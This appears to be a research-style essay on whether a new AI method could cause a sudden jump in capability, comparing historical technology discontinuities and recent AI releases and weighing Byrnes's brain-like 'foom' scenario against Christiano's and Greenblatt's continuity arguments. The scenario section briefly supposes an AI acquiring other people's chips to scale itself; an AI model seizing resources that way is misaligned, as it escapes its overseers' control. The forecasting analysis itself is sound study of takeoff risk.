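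In some kinds of work, AI is already partway through the human range. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matches human experts at judging research ideas, on tasks with checkable answers. If such a system is at 3 SD, a new method needs an edge of only about 46 at release to pass the best person in the field. As incumbents improve, a smaller edge is enough to reach superhuman ability, but the jump also skips less of the range, because the public will already have used expert-level AI.

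## What past changes of method did to progress

We can roughly check the worked model against history, because people have replaced one method with another many times and often recorded the results. The broadest survey of such records is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues last updated substantially in 2020. They started with inventions that sounded abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each, they chose a measure it might have improved, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the record obviously broke from it.

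The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Of the 39 jumps of more than a hundred years, only 14 were robust, and these came from ten events. The team chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

| Event | What it improved | Years of progress | Where the advance came from |
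|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | both |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | new method |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | large project |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | new method |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | large project |
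| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | new method |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | both |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 | new method |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | new method |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | new method |

The last column is a judgement and not part of the survey. The pyramid was a huge undertaking that also used a new way of building. The bridge relied on a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck.

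Neither of the two pure projects led to further progress for a long time. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The Paris Gun fired shells 42 kilometres high, but they were small and inaccurate. New methods were more likely to start a faster trend. Fifteen of the survey's trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those a change of pace coincided with a jump.

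### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, the best rating rose from about 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500.

The old trend was two doublings in a thousand years. Nuclear weapons added eleven more at once, equal to about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate of 500 years per doubling. This is close to AI Impacts' figure of 7,000 years.

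Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. The delay of more than six years didn't erode the bomb's advantage, because chemical explosives hardly improved in the meantime. In AI, where existing methods improve about 15-fold a year, a new method with the same 2,250-fold edge and the same delay would arrive more than four orders of magnitude behind the frontier.

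It was also impossible to start by selling a nuclear explosive slightly better than TNT and then improve it gradually. A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass of material, and a smaller amount can't sustain a chain reaction.

It is much less clear that nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive energy per dollar. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the three bombs exploded in 1945 released as much energy as about 57,000 tonnes of TNT. That comes to about $400 for the energy in a kilogram of TNT, while the TNT itself costs a few dollars. Later bombs were far cheaper because the factories already existed, but AI Impacts still found no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. It calls the evidence for this weak.

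An efficiency edge in AI is more like a drop in cost than a jump in performance. The atomic bomb shows that a new principle and enormous spending can together produce a huge jump in performance, but it is much weaker evidence that a new method can suddenly make the same performance thousands of times cheaper.

### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first known superconductor, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (about four degrees above absolute zero). Researchers discovered this in 1911 and then raised the record temperature by about 0.41 kelvin a year. The standard theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

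In 1986, two physicists found superconductivity at around that limit in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, a material hardly anyone had considered. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of only 26 years of progress at the old pace. The following year, other researchers changed the recipe and reached about 93 kelvin, nearly 60 kelvin above the 1986 record, which was a jump of 140 years. Further records followed quickly, and the average pace rose to 5.7 kelvin a year.

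The first version of the new method was therefore barely better than the old one, and people other than its discoverers made the largest advance. They needed only months to exploit the published idea because a laboratory can mix and bake a new ceramic in days. This closely resembles the case in the worked model where a published method causes a sharper jump than a secret one.

A material can also set a record long before it is widely used. The new ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and most hospital scanners still use the older metal superconductors.

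### Why a fast trend hides large advances

Measuring an advance in years of earlier progress makes it look big if the field had been improving slowly. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, and it counts as 351 years of progress because liners had been improving slowly. At AI's pace of 15-fold a year, existing methods gain fourfold in effective compute in six months. A fivefold gain, like the *Great Eastern*'s, would take them seven months, and a 35-fold gain, like the R-7 missile's, would take about fifteen months.

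Of the ten largest events in the survey, only nuclear weapons seem to have improved their measure by more than 250-fold, the improvement a challenger needs for a one-year jump after a year's scale-up. This comparison is loose, because a gain in speed or weight isn't really equivalent to the same multiple of effective compute.

The land speed record shows that a change of method may not register as a jump when progress is fast. Around the time of the first jet-powered cars, the record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising 164. Measured against the trend across all the records, there was no jump worth more than ten years of progress, because the new records came so close together. When AI Impacts instead treated the history as several separate straight lines, it found four jumps, worth 12 to 25 years each.

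The choice of baseline matters even more when progress is already accelerating. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that steeper curve. AI in 2026 has the same ambiguity, because a system that looks a year early on the 2025 trend could be roughly on time if the pace has doubled.

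We can therefore learn little about AI from the survey's finding that jumps worth a century of progress are rare. The survey's cases are more useful for identifying the conditions that produce a jump.

### AlexNet

Only two of the survey's trends concern AI. One is the rating of the best chess program, which rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. Its most noticeable point, in 2008, was only about four years ahead of trend. The other is image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest and led much of the field to switch to deep learning.

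Entrants in the ImageNet competition had to name the object in a photograph and could make five guesses. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012. That drop of 9.4 percentage points equals about four years of progress at the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year. It came in one year, so the jump put results about three years ahead of the trend. Measured by proportional reductions in the error, the jump was about four years. Both figures are below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. Two years of earlier data are also very weak evidence of a trend.

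Results from the following years make AlexNet look more like the start of faster progress than a one-time jump. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. In proportional terms, progress after 2011 was about five times as fast as before, and the 2012 drop was fairly typical of the new pace.

Convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, were more than twenty years old by 2012. The new elements were 1.2 million labelled photographs and two gaming graphics cards, on which the team trained the network for about six days. Older techniques had also stopped improving, and the best 2012 entry that used them had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. When g is close to zero and the scale-up period is a matter of days, even a modest edge produces a jump.

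### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins, is a better candidate for a jump. Every two years, biologists hold a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, with about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, the best team's median score mostly stayed between 30 and 40 in the decade to 2016. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020.

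If the old trend was at most a point a year, the 2018 advance of nearly 20 points put results more than 15 years ahead of it. The 2020 jump was at least 25 years relative to the old decade's trend, but only about one year relative to the pace from 2016 to 2018.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, predicted the distances between parts of a protein and then fitted a structure to them. For the 2020 version, DeepMind rebuilt the system around the transformer's attention mechanism and had the network produce the structure directly. Training took less than two weeks on 128 processor cores, a small amount of compute even then. Nobody seems to have measured how much compute the 2018 method would have needed to match the 2020 version, and it might not have matched it with any amount.

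AlphaFold is the best AI example of a new method causing a large jump. Before the 2020 contest, most specialists had expected protein structure prediction to take many more years to solve. But the conditions were favourable, because DeepMind was mainly competing with university groups that had little money, and it could work in private between contests. Others followed quickly once the result was public, and a University of Washington team released a system that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy about eight months after the contest.

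### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the most relevant case, because they changed the best general-purpose AI while several rich companies were competing to build it. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The table converts each release's gain in score into months of progress at the earlier pace. A system's surplus is that number of months minus the number of months since the previous best system was released.

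| System | Date | Score | Progress at the old pace | Time since previous best | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 5.7 months | 0.4 months | 5.4 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 5.9 months | 3.6 months | 2.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 8.4 months | 3.2 months | 5.3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 144.0 | 2.5 months | 3.7 months | −1.2 months |
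| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 3.9 months | 0.2 months | 3.7 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 5.3 months | 1.4 months | 3.9 months |

(Two or three OpenAI systems between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, with small gains, are left out.)

No reasoning model was more than about five months ahead of the trend at release. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model, was about as far ahead, so o1 was no more abrupt a jump than a good release by the old method. The scores are also uncertain by several points, and at eight points per year of progress, a five-month lead is only about three points.

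However, the gains added up. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose by about 26 points, which would have taken three years at the old pace. The trend bent upward, leaving the frontier about a year and a half ahead of its old path. If a year of progress equaled 1.2 orders of magnitude, that lead corresponds to an efficiency edge of about 75 times, far more than the tenfold gain measured for the first reasoning models.

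The estimated break in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and even the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, in August 2024, is before that release. One possible reason for the early date is that Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet. If a small jump came with the change in slope, the best fit would start the steeper line before the change happened. The evidence for two lines over one is good but not overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, and Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit better.

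In Kaplan's figures, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the index at almost the same pretraining loss, which helps separate the effect of the new method from that of ordinary scaling. At 8.3 points a year, that gain would take 2.6 years, but OpenAI achieved it in eleven months.

OpenAI's own models were thus about 1.7 years ahead of the old pace, much more than any surplus in the table. The industry's frontier moved less because Google's and Anthropic's best models were already ahead of GPT-4o when the first reasoning models appeared. Only the part of a new method's gain that exceeds the best rival model moves the frontier.

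Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which also have nearly equal losses, show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.6 came four months after 3.5 and scored three points higher, in line with the old trend. Claude 3.7 came another four months later and scored seven points higher than 3.6, which put it about half a year ahead of that trend. It was the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

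In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when pretraining loss stays the same, the scores of models that anyone can download rise about half as fast as the best such models improve overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. That fits the idea that reasoning training and other stages after pretraining became a second source of progress and roughly doubled the total. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading labs. The share of improvement at fixed loss was probably higher at OpenAI, since its published losses hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out.

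These numbers also show that an established measure can miss the gains from a new method. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that labs use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. A new method that doesn't learn by predicting text might have no comparable loss.

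### DeepSeek-V3

An efficiency gain can easily look like a break from the trend, as DeepSeek-V3's did. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. That looks like an 11-fold saving, and it alarmed investors in American AI companies when it became widely known in January 2025.

Llama 3.1 405B is a poor reference for DeepSeek V3 because Meta used a dense model and an unusual amount of compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is a better one. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained it with 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations and that DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.4 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many.

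In his January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei argued that even an eightfold saving would be on trend:

1. Training costs for a given level of ability were falling about fourfold a year, and the American models were by then about a year old.
2. V3 was also somewhat weaker than those models, which he put at another factor of 2.
3. Four times two is eight, so no special breakthrough was needed.

Amodei runs a competitor, and the second step is debatable. On METR's tests, V3 could handle 18.5-minute tasks and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18.7-minute ones, although both figures are very uncertain. If the two models were equally good, a factor of 2 remains, or about three months of progress at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The check is also not wholly independent, because Epoch AI's figure for Claude relies on Amodei's remark that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

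V3 didn't advance the best available AI. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 nine days earlier, and it could do tasks about twice as long as V3 could. DeepSeek's eightfold saving offset having roughly an eighth of the compute, so V3 matched a six-month-old model. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, above OpenAI's first reasoning models from September and three points below o1. OpenAI had kept the details of its method secret, yet its lead over a much poorer lab was only a few months.

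### Claude Mythos and the return of scale

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress on Anthropic's capability index in about two months, a surplus of around half a year. Anthropic's charts of how quickly its staff wrote code showed an even clearer jump. The company presented this as evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, but a simpler explanation is that Mythos was a much larger model.

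The size of the step is compatible with that. Anthropic's earlier trend was 13.6 points a year, or about nine points in eight months. On Epoch AI's index, the largest Llama 3.1 model scores 12 points more than the smallest and used about 50 times as much training compute. For Llama 2, the gap is 19 points with only ten times as much compute. If Mythos gained at rates like these, anything from 3 to 18 times as much compute would account for nine points. Anthropic hasn't published the actual increase in compute.

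The next model supports the same explanation. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and landed only one point above the line through Anthropic's earlier models. If Mythos had owed its lead to a general improvement in methods, one would expect a later model to share more of it. (Opus 4.7 may have been too far along to benefit.)

Mythos's larger scale doesn't explain all the progress that followed. If it did, progress should have returned to its old rate after the jump, but it stayed faster in dprkay's redrawn version of METR's graph. So Mythos looks like a jump of about half a year from a bigger model, followed by faster progress with other causes.

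More compute doesn't always produce a new best model. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it appeared in February 2025, but it scored five points lower than o1, which was two months old. Mythos benefited from combining a large model with reasoning training.

The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026 may not have needed a new paradigm either, if gw is right that it came largely from overdue research. Only five or six months separated the first of the new models from GPT-6.2, which is long enough for one more large run. An incumbent with unused improvements and compute can therefore produce what looks like a breakthrough, and outsiders might wrongly credit a new method.

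### Why new methods often arrive smoothly

One explanation for the smooth record is that people switch to a new method as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. A new method usually starts out much worse, and its supporters improve it out of public view or for niche uses before everyone else adopts it. The best available performance then looks continuous even though the method behind it has changed completely.

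Some new methods were only slightly better than the old ones at first. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were only three or four points ahead of the best older model when they were released, and much better versions followed within months. The first copper-oxide superconductor was also only slightly better than the metals before it. The transformer beat earlier translation systems by a modest margin, and its advantage grew as labs scaled it up.

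The other cases show where the explanation fails. Sometimes a new method can't compete at all until it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly the whole way. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919, planes had the range and were four times as fast as ships, so a single record reflected sixteen years of steady improvement.

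Anyone who had followed the range of aeroplanes could have predicted that record. The equivalent in AI might be a method that learns very efficiently but can't yet use language. It would score almost nothing on the usual tests until it could, so only people who tested it on other tasks would see its progress.

A developer working in private can also wait to release a new method until it is far better than its rivals. DeepMind had no reason to publish an AlphaFold that was only slightly better, because it had no product to sell and CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, took place only every two years. Most AI companies sell products and release models every few months, so they have more reason to release small improvements.

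The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, it represented 2,085 years of progress, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A new kind of AI could likewise jump ahead on some tasks while remaining far behind on others, and a broad index would show little or no gain.

Broad measures of AI progress tend to be smooth even when methods change. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combined patents, publications and machine-learning tests into an index and found exponential growth at roughly constant rates over long periods that included several changes of method. But such an index averages many fields, so a jump as large as AlphaFold's in one of them would barely show.

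### The chance of a rare, large edge

If developers usually adopt a method when it is slightly better, the size of the step at adoption is almost no guide to how large its edge will become. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was hundreds of times as efficient as an LSTM by 2023, but no single release delivered that gain. Progress can therefore be smooth even when a method's edge eventually becomes very large.

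There are also too few cases to rule out a rare event. If n changes of method have all been smooth, the chance that the next one causes a jump could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence:

| Changes of method, all smooth | Highest chance of a jump still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Epoch AI's index begins in late 2021, and reasoning training is the only clear change of method in the best general-purpose AI since then. Labs added it to models they had already pretrained, so it didn't replace the old paradigm. The transformer and perhaps AlexNet are earlier examples, but AI was a much smaller field then, with less money and slower incumbents.

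AI Impacts' larger sample doesn't solve this, because the team collected trends rather than methods. Nobody knows how many new methods in the same fields produced no jump. The survey reports that large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in its trends on average, so ordinary improvements accounted for most of the progress even where the team expected to find jumps.

The conditions behind the jumps are more informative than their frequency. Explosives, ocean liners and protein prediction had all been improving slowly when the new method arrived, and image recognition had almost stalled. In general-purpose AI, by contrast, the leading developers improve their systems many times faster, watch for new ideas and can try one within months. An edge that would have transformed one of those older fields might therefore advance the AI frontier by only a few months' worth of progress.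 The same edge would cause a larger jump if large language models stopped improving before the better method appeared.

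## The dispute over a brain-like method

Past changes of method give little reason to expect a leap of several years' progress in general-purpose AI. The main case for expecting one comes from biology. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the human brain runs a learning algorithm far better than anything in today's AI, and that somebody will eventually reinvent it. He expects a small group with a few chips to then take the resulting AI from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance instead picture a smooth path from today's language models.

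### Byrnes's case

Byrnes bases his argument on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks more or less all of it runs one general learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. He also thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet with this one design, humans developed farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, although neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that people will probably find it in 5 to 25 years.

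He adds several guesses about what happens then:

- Training a human-level AI from scratch would take something like one gaming graphics card, and 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. He is thinking of GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10²².
- In practice, researchers would use ten H100s or so, and a training run would take a couple of weeks.
- Once the method does anything that looks impressive beside existing AI, 0 to 30 person-years of research remain before superintelligence. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which has millions of person-years in the same gap.
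- That passage takes two years at most. It could take almost no time, if a single training run carries the method past both points.

The third guess relies on a contrast with language models, which get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early but limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Byrnes thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting such a system to do useful intellectual work. Every obstacle he can imagine on the way to superintelligence would have stopped the system before it could do such work. Once it could, its developers could add neurons, speed it up, or run many copies that share what they learn.

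He also doubts that anyone would sell the early versions. Cheap experiments don't need customers to pay for them, and engineers would do better to improve the current version than to turn it into a product. If he is right, developers would skip the weak early releases that, in the worked model, turn most of a jump into a bend.

### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano set out the opposing view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that an AI that is worse than people can also benefit from more speed, more copies or a larger network, so developers will use these advantages early to make up for whatever the AI lacks. As a result, he expected world output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. In response to the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution wasn't selecting them for science or technology, so a modest change in the brain could greatly improve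 abilities that had not yet been optimised. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, which leaves less to gain at once.

In 2021, Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden view. Christiano often argues that if a much more powerful method existed, somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive suddenly, years after they became possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved by 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that some ideas are simple in hindsight but still very hard to find.

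Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one forecast on which they differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, though the question was more about how soon AI would improve than about how abruptly. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, updates by the same amount towards the gradual view, because it predicted the massive investment in AI that has happened, while Yudkowsky's view predicted almost nothing about investment.

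In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt applies Christiano's argument to a paradigm unrelated to language models. He argues that researchers will have a poor version of the new algorithm before they have a good one. They may combine it with language models, and they will probably run it on enormous clusters, because compute can make up for an inefficient method. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argues that a simple core doesn't imply quick progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet such models took many years of research to develop.

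Greenblatt suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. Another comment puts a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so the early version would need 3 × 10²⁶. This costs about $560 million at the worked model's prices, which a leading lab could afford today. Reaching Byrnes's 2 × 10²² would require making the method 15,000 times as efficient. That takes seven years if efficiency improves fourfold a year, Amodei's guess for language models, and about four years if it improves tenfold a year. Byrnes's two-year limit therefore requires the new method to improve much faster than language models have, or to start close to its final efficiency.

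### Imitation and the human range

Greenblatt objects to the AlphaZero comparison mainly because developers don't have to start from nothing. Almost any paradigm can mix imitation with trial and error, so developers could use 10²⁶ operations to train an early brain-like system to imitate the best human data. It would then become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and progress would be smoother.

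Byrnes replies with an example in which Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, and she answers "Huh?" A language model trained on the same conversation would learn to say what Bob said whenever that situation came up. Byrnes thinks that if surgeons could install a module in Alice's brain that made her do this, it would hinder her learning. People learn to predict one another, but they don't automatically turn those predictions into their own speech. He therefore expects a mixture of the two approaches to be no better than a language model. Such a system wouldn't contradict his claim about 0 to 30 person-years, which only covers the period after a method starts to do impressive things that language models can't.

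Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, whether or not one calls it prediction. If human data helps at all, he argues, a system's capability will pass through the human range more gradually. His argument is stronger than Byrnes's, whose example shows that one crude form of imitation would do harm. Smooth progress only requires developers to find some form that helps.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about an analogy to Go. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt notes that the older programs were already fairly strong, and that computers took many years to pass through the human range. If the analogy holds, language models will automate a good deal of human work first, and the new paradigm will then overtake the best people over a year or two using vast amounts of compute, which is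 very different from the "brain in a basement" scenario.

Greenblatt also estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled player, 2 SD above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 SD. At 1.2 SD per order of magnitude, the rate he expects when AI is matching top humans, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times more.

### Whether half a brain is any use

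Another commenter argues that because natural selection works in small steps and keeps the ones that help, the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, get an AI that is mediocre or extremely expensive to run, and then need a lot more work to find the rest. The commenter grants that one part could supply most of the value.

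One reply is that the brain may be like a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Rat brains may also already contain all the fundamental ideas, and the changes between rats and humans may have dealt with problems like blood supply and brain cancer, which don't matter on a chip. This is a good answer to the claim that a partial copy has to work, but it applies better to researchers who copy the brain directly than to those who try anything that might improve on existing AI.

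Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, and thinks they will be so much worse than language models that hardly anyone will care. He also doubts that developers could add parts of the brain's design to language models, because AI researchers lack the cortex's learning mechanism but already know about the brain's others and use them where they help.

Several commenters under *Foom & Doom 1* doubt even this. One, who has modelled other parts of the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that the missing pieces are elsewhere, so a human-level AI would be a language model with some additions. Another quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". This commenter also notes that several rival architectures match the transformer but don't substantially beat it, which suggests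 a shared bottleneck. If these commenters are right, the new method will be an upgrade to language models that incumbents can include in their next training run.

Byrnes asks his opponents what bottleneck would make progress smooth. It would have to let the method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in 100,000 existing papers about the brain. Greenblatt answers that the bottleneck is efficiency. He argues that getting from 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient will take a while, and that until then developers may have to wait for more chips.

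### The compute ratio in years of progress

The claim about training compute can be tested separately from the others. The table compares a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations with three estimates of the compute needed for brain-like training. It converts each ratio into years of progress at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and at 2.4 in case the pace has doubled.

| Estimate | Operations | Ratio to 10²⁶ | OOMs | Years at 1.2 | Years at 2.4 |
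|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 330× | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Byrnes, 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 5,000× | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Byrnes, ten H100s for two weeks | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 28,000× | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The lifetime figure comes to about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second over 20 years, half the rated speed of one H100. It is very rough because estimates of what the brain computes differ by several OOMs, and each OOM of error changes the result by ten months at the slower pace. The last row assumes 30% utilisation, as in the worked model. If the frontier run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, every ratio would be five times as large, which would add seven months at the slower pace.

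Even if a method as efficient as Byrnes expects replaced language models overnight, the efficiency ratio alone would be worth three or four years of progress at the 2025 pace, and less than two at the faster pace. This assumes that a lab gives the new method a full-size training run. A small group that trains with 2 × 10²² operations has 1/5,000 of the compute, which cancels an efficiency edge of 5,000. The group would match the best existing AI for about $37,000, which would be astonishing but wouldn't advance the frontier. If it took two years, Byrnes's upper limit, incumbents would by then be 2.4 orders of magnitude ahead.

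If the brain-like AI is also more capable than existing AI, these ratios are only lower bounds on the edge. Suppose the incumbents' methods would need 10²⁸ operations to match what the new method does with 2 × 10²². The edge is then 500,000 instead of 5,000, and the small group's system is 2 OOMs ahead of the frontier. For breadth of knowledge, the ratios overstate the edge, because existing AI already beats people there.

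The ratio is far too small to explain superintelligence. On Greenblatt's skill scale, superintelligence is more than 8 OOMs beyond the best human. Even if a training run of 10²⁶ operations already produced an AI as good as the best human, training a superintelligence with 2 × 10²² operations would require an efficiency edge of 12 OOMs, or ten years of progress.

Byrnes wouldn't measure it that way, because much of the superintelligence he describes comes from speed and numbers. He imagines a million very fast copies of a genius, all able to read one another's minds. But if each copy needs roughly one gaming card, running them all would take about a million cards. A small group might invent the method in a basement, but to run it on that scale, the group or its AI would have to get hold of other people's chips.

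### What would make the jump sharp

Capability could jump very sharply even if the new method had no compute advantage and needed 10²⁶ operations. Suppose language models had stopped improving while they still couldn't run a company, and only ten person-years of research remained. A leading lab could finish the research within months, do one large training run, and release a system that no earlier one came close to.

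Suppose the method needs only 2 × 10²² operations, but the research takes a decade and each year's version is somewhat more useful than the last. The capability trend might change slope, but capability wouldn't jump. So the sharp jump Byrnes expects depends mainly on how little research remains and on language models hitting a ceiling. The compute ratio matters more for who can build the AI and whether governments can stop them. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known and developed.

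Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. This estimate assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. In two weeks, 32 H100s perform about 10²² operations, half of Byrnes's figure.

He thought a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress, or about 400 times more effective compute, was much more likely. He gave it about a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of happening before extreme superintelligence. The human-lifetime ratio of 330 is close to that 400-fold increase.

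### How quickly a method reaches its ceiling

In 2026, Byrnes looked for evidence in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two schools of thought. According to the first, people who try to do something in machine learning very quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. According to the second, many thousands of person-years of small improvements lie ahead, together worth orders of magnitude in efficiency. Byrnes belongs to the first school himself, though he loosely associates it with Christiano, and it supports his expectation of a sudden jump. His evidence for it is his low estimate of how much researchers have improved the core algorithm since the transformer.

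In the worked model, the size of the jump depends heavily on which school is right. Consider the case of a method with a mature edge of 5,000, full compute and no delay. If its first working version is within a factor of 10 of the mature one, that version has an edge of at least 500 and causes a jump of more than two years. If a 1,000-fold improvement is still to come, the first version has an edge of 5 and causes a jump of seven months, and the rest of the gain arrives gradually.

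Language models support the first school only if one ignores much of what improved them, such as better data and reasoning training. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AI wouldn't get its capabilities from training data, and that its small training runs would let researchers test ideas much faster. He repeated the point about data and compute in July 2026, in an addition to *Foom & Doom 1*. Both replies rest on assumptions about the new paradigm that his critics dispute. He grants that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way, and says a study of image recognition, which he hadn't checked, might show something different.

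### Language models since June 2025

The claim that language models have a ceiling is the part of the argument that events can test soonest. In 2025, Byrnes believed that no language model would ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever developers added to it. Language models have become much more capable since then. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts three major steps up in language models and coding agents in the year that began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

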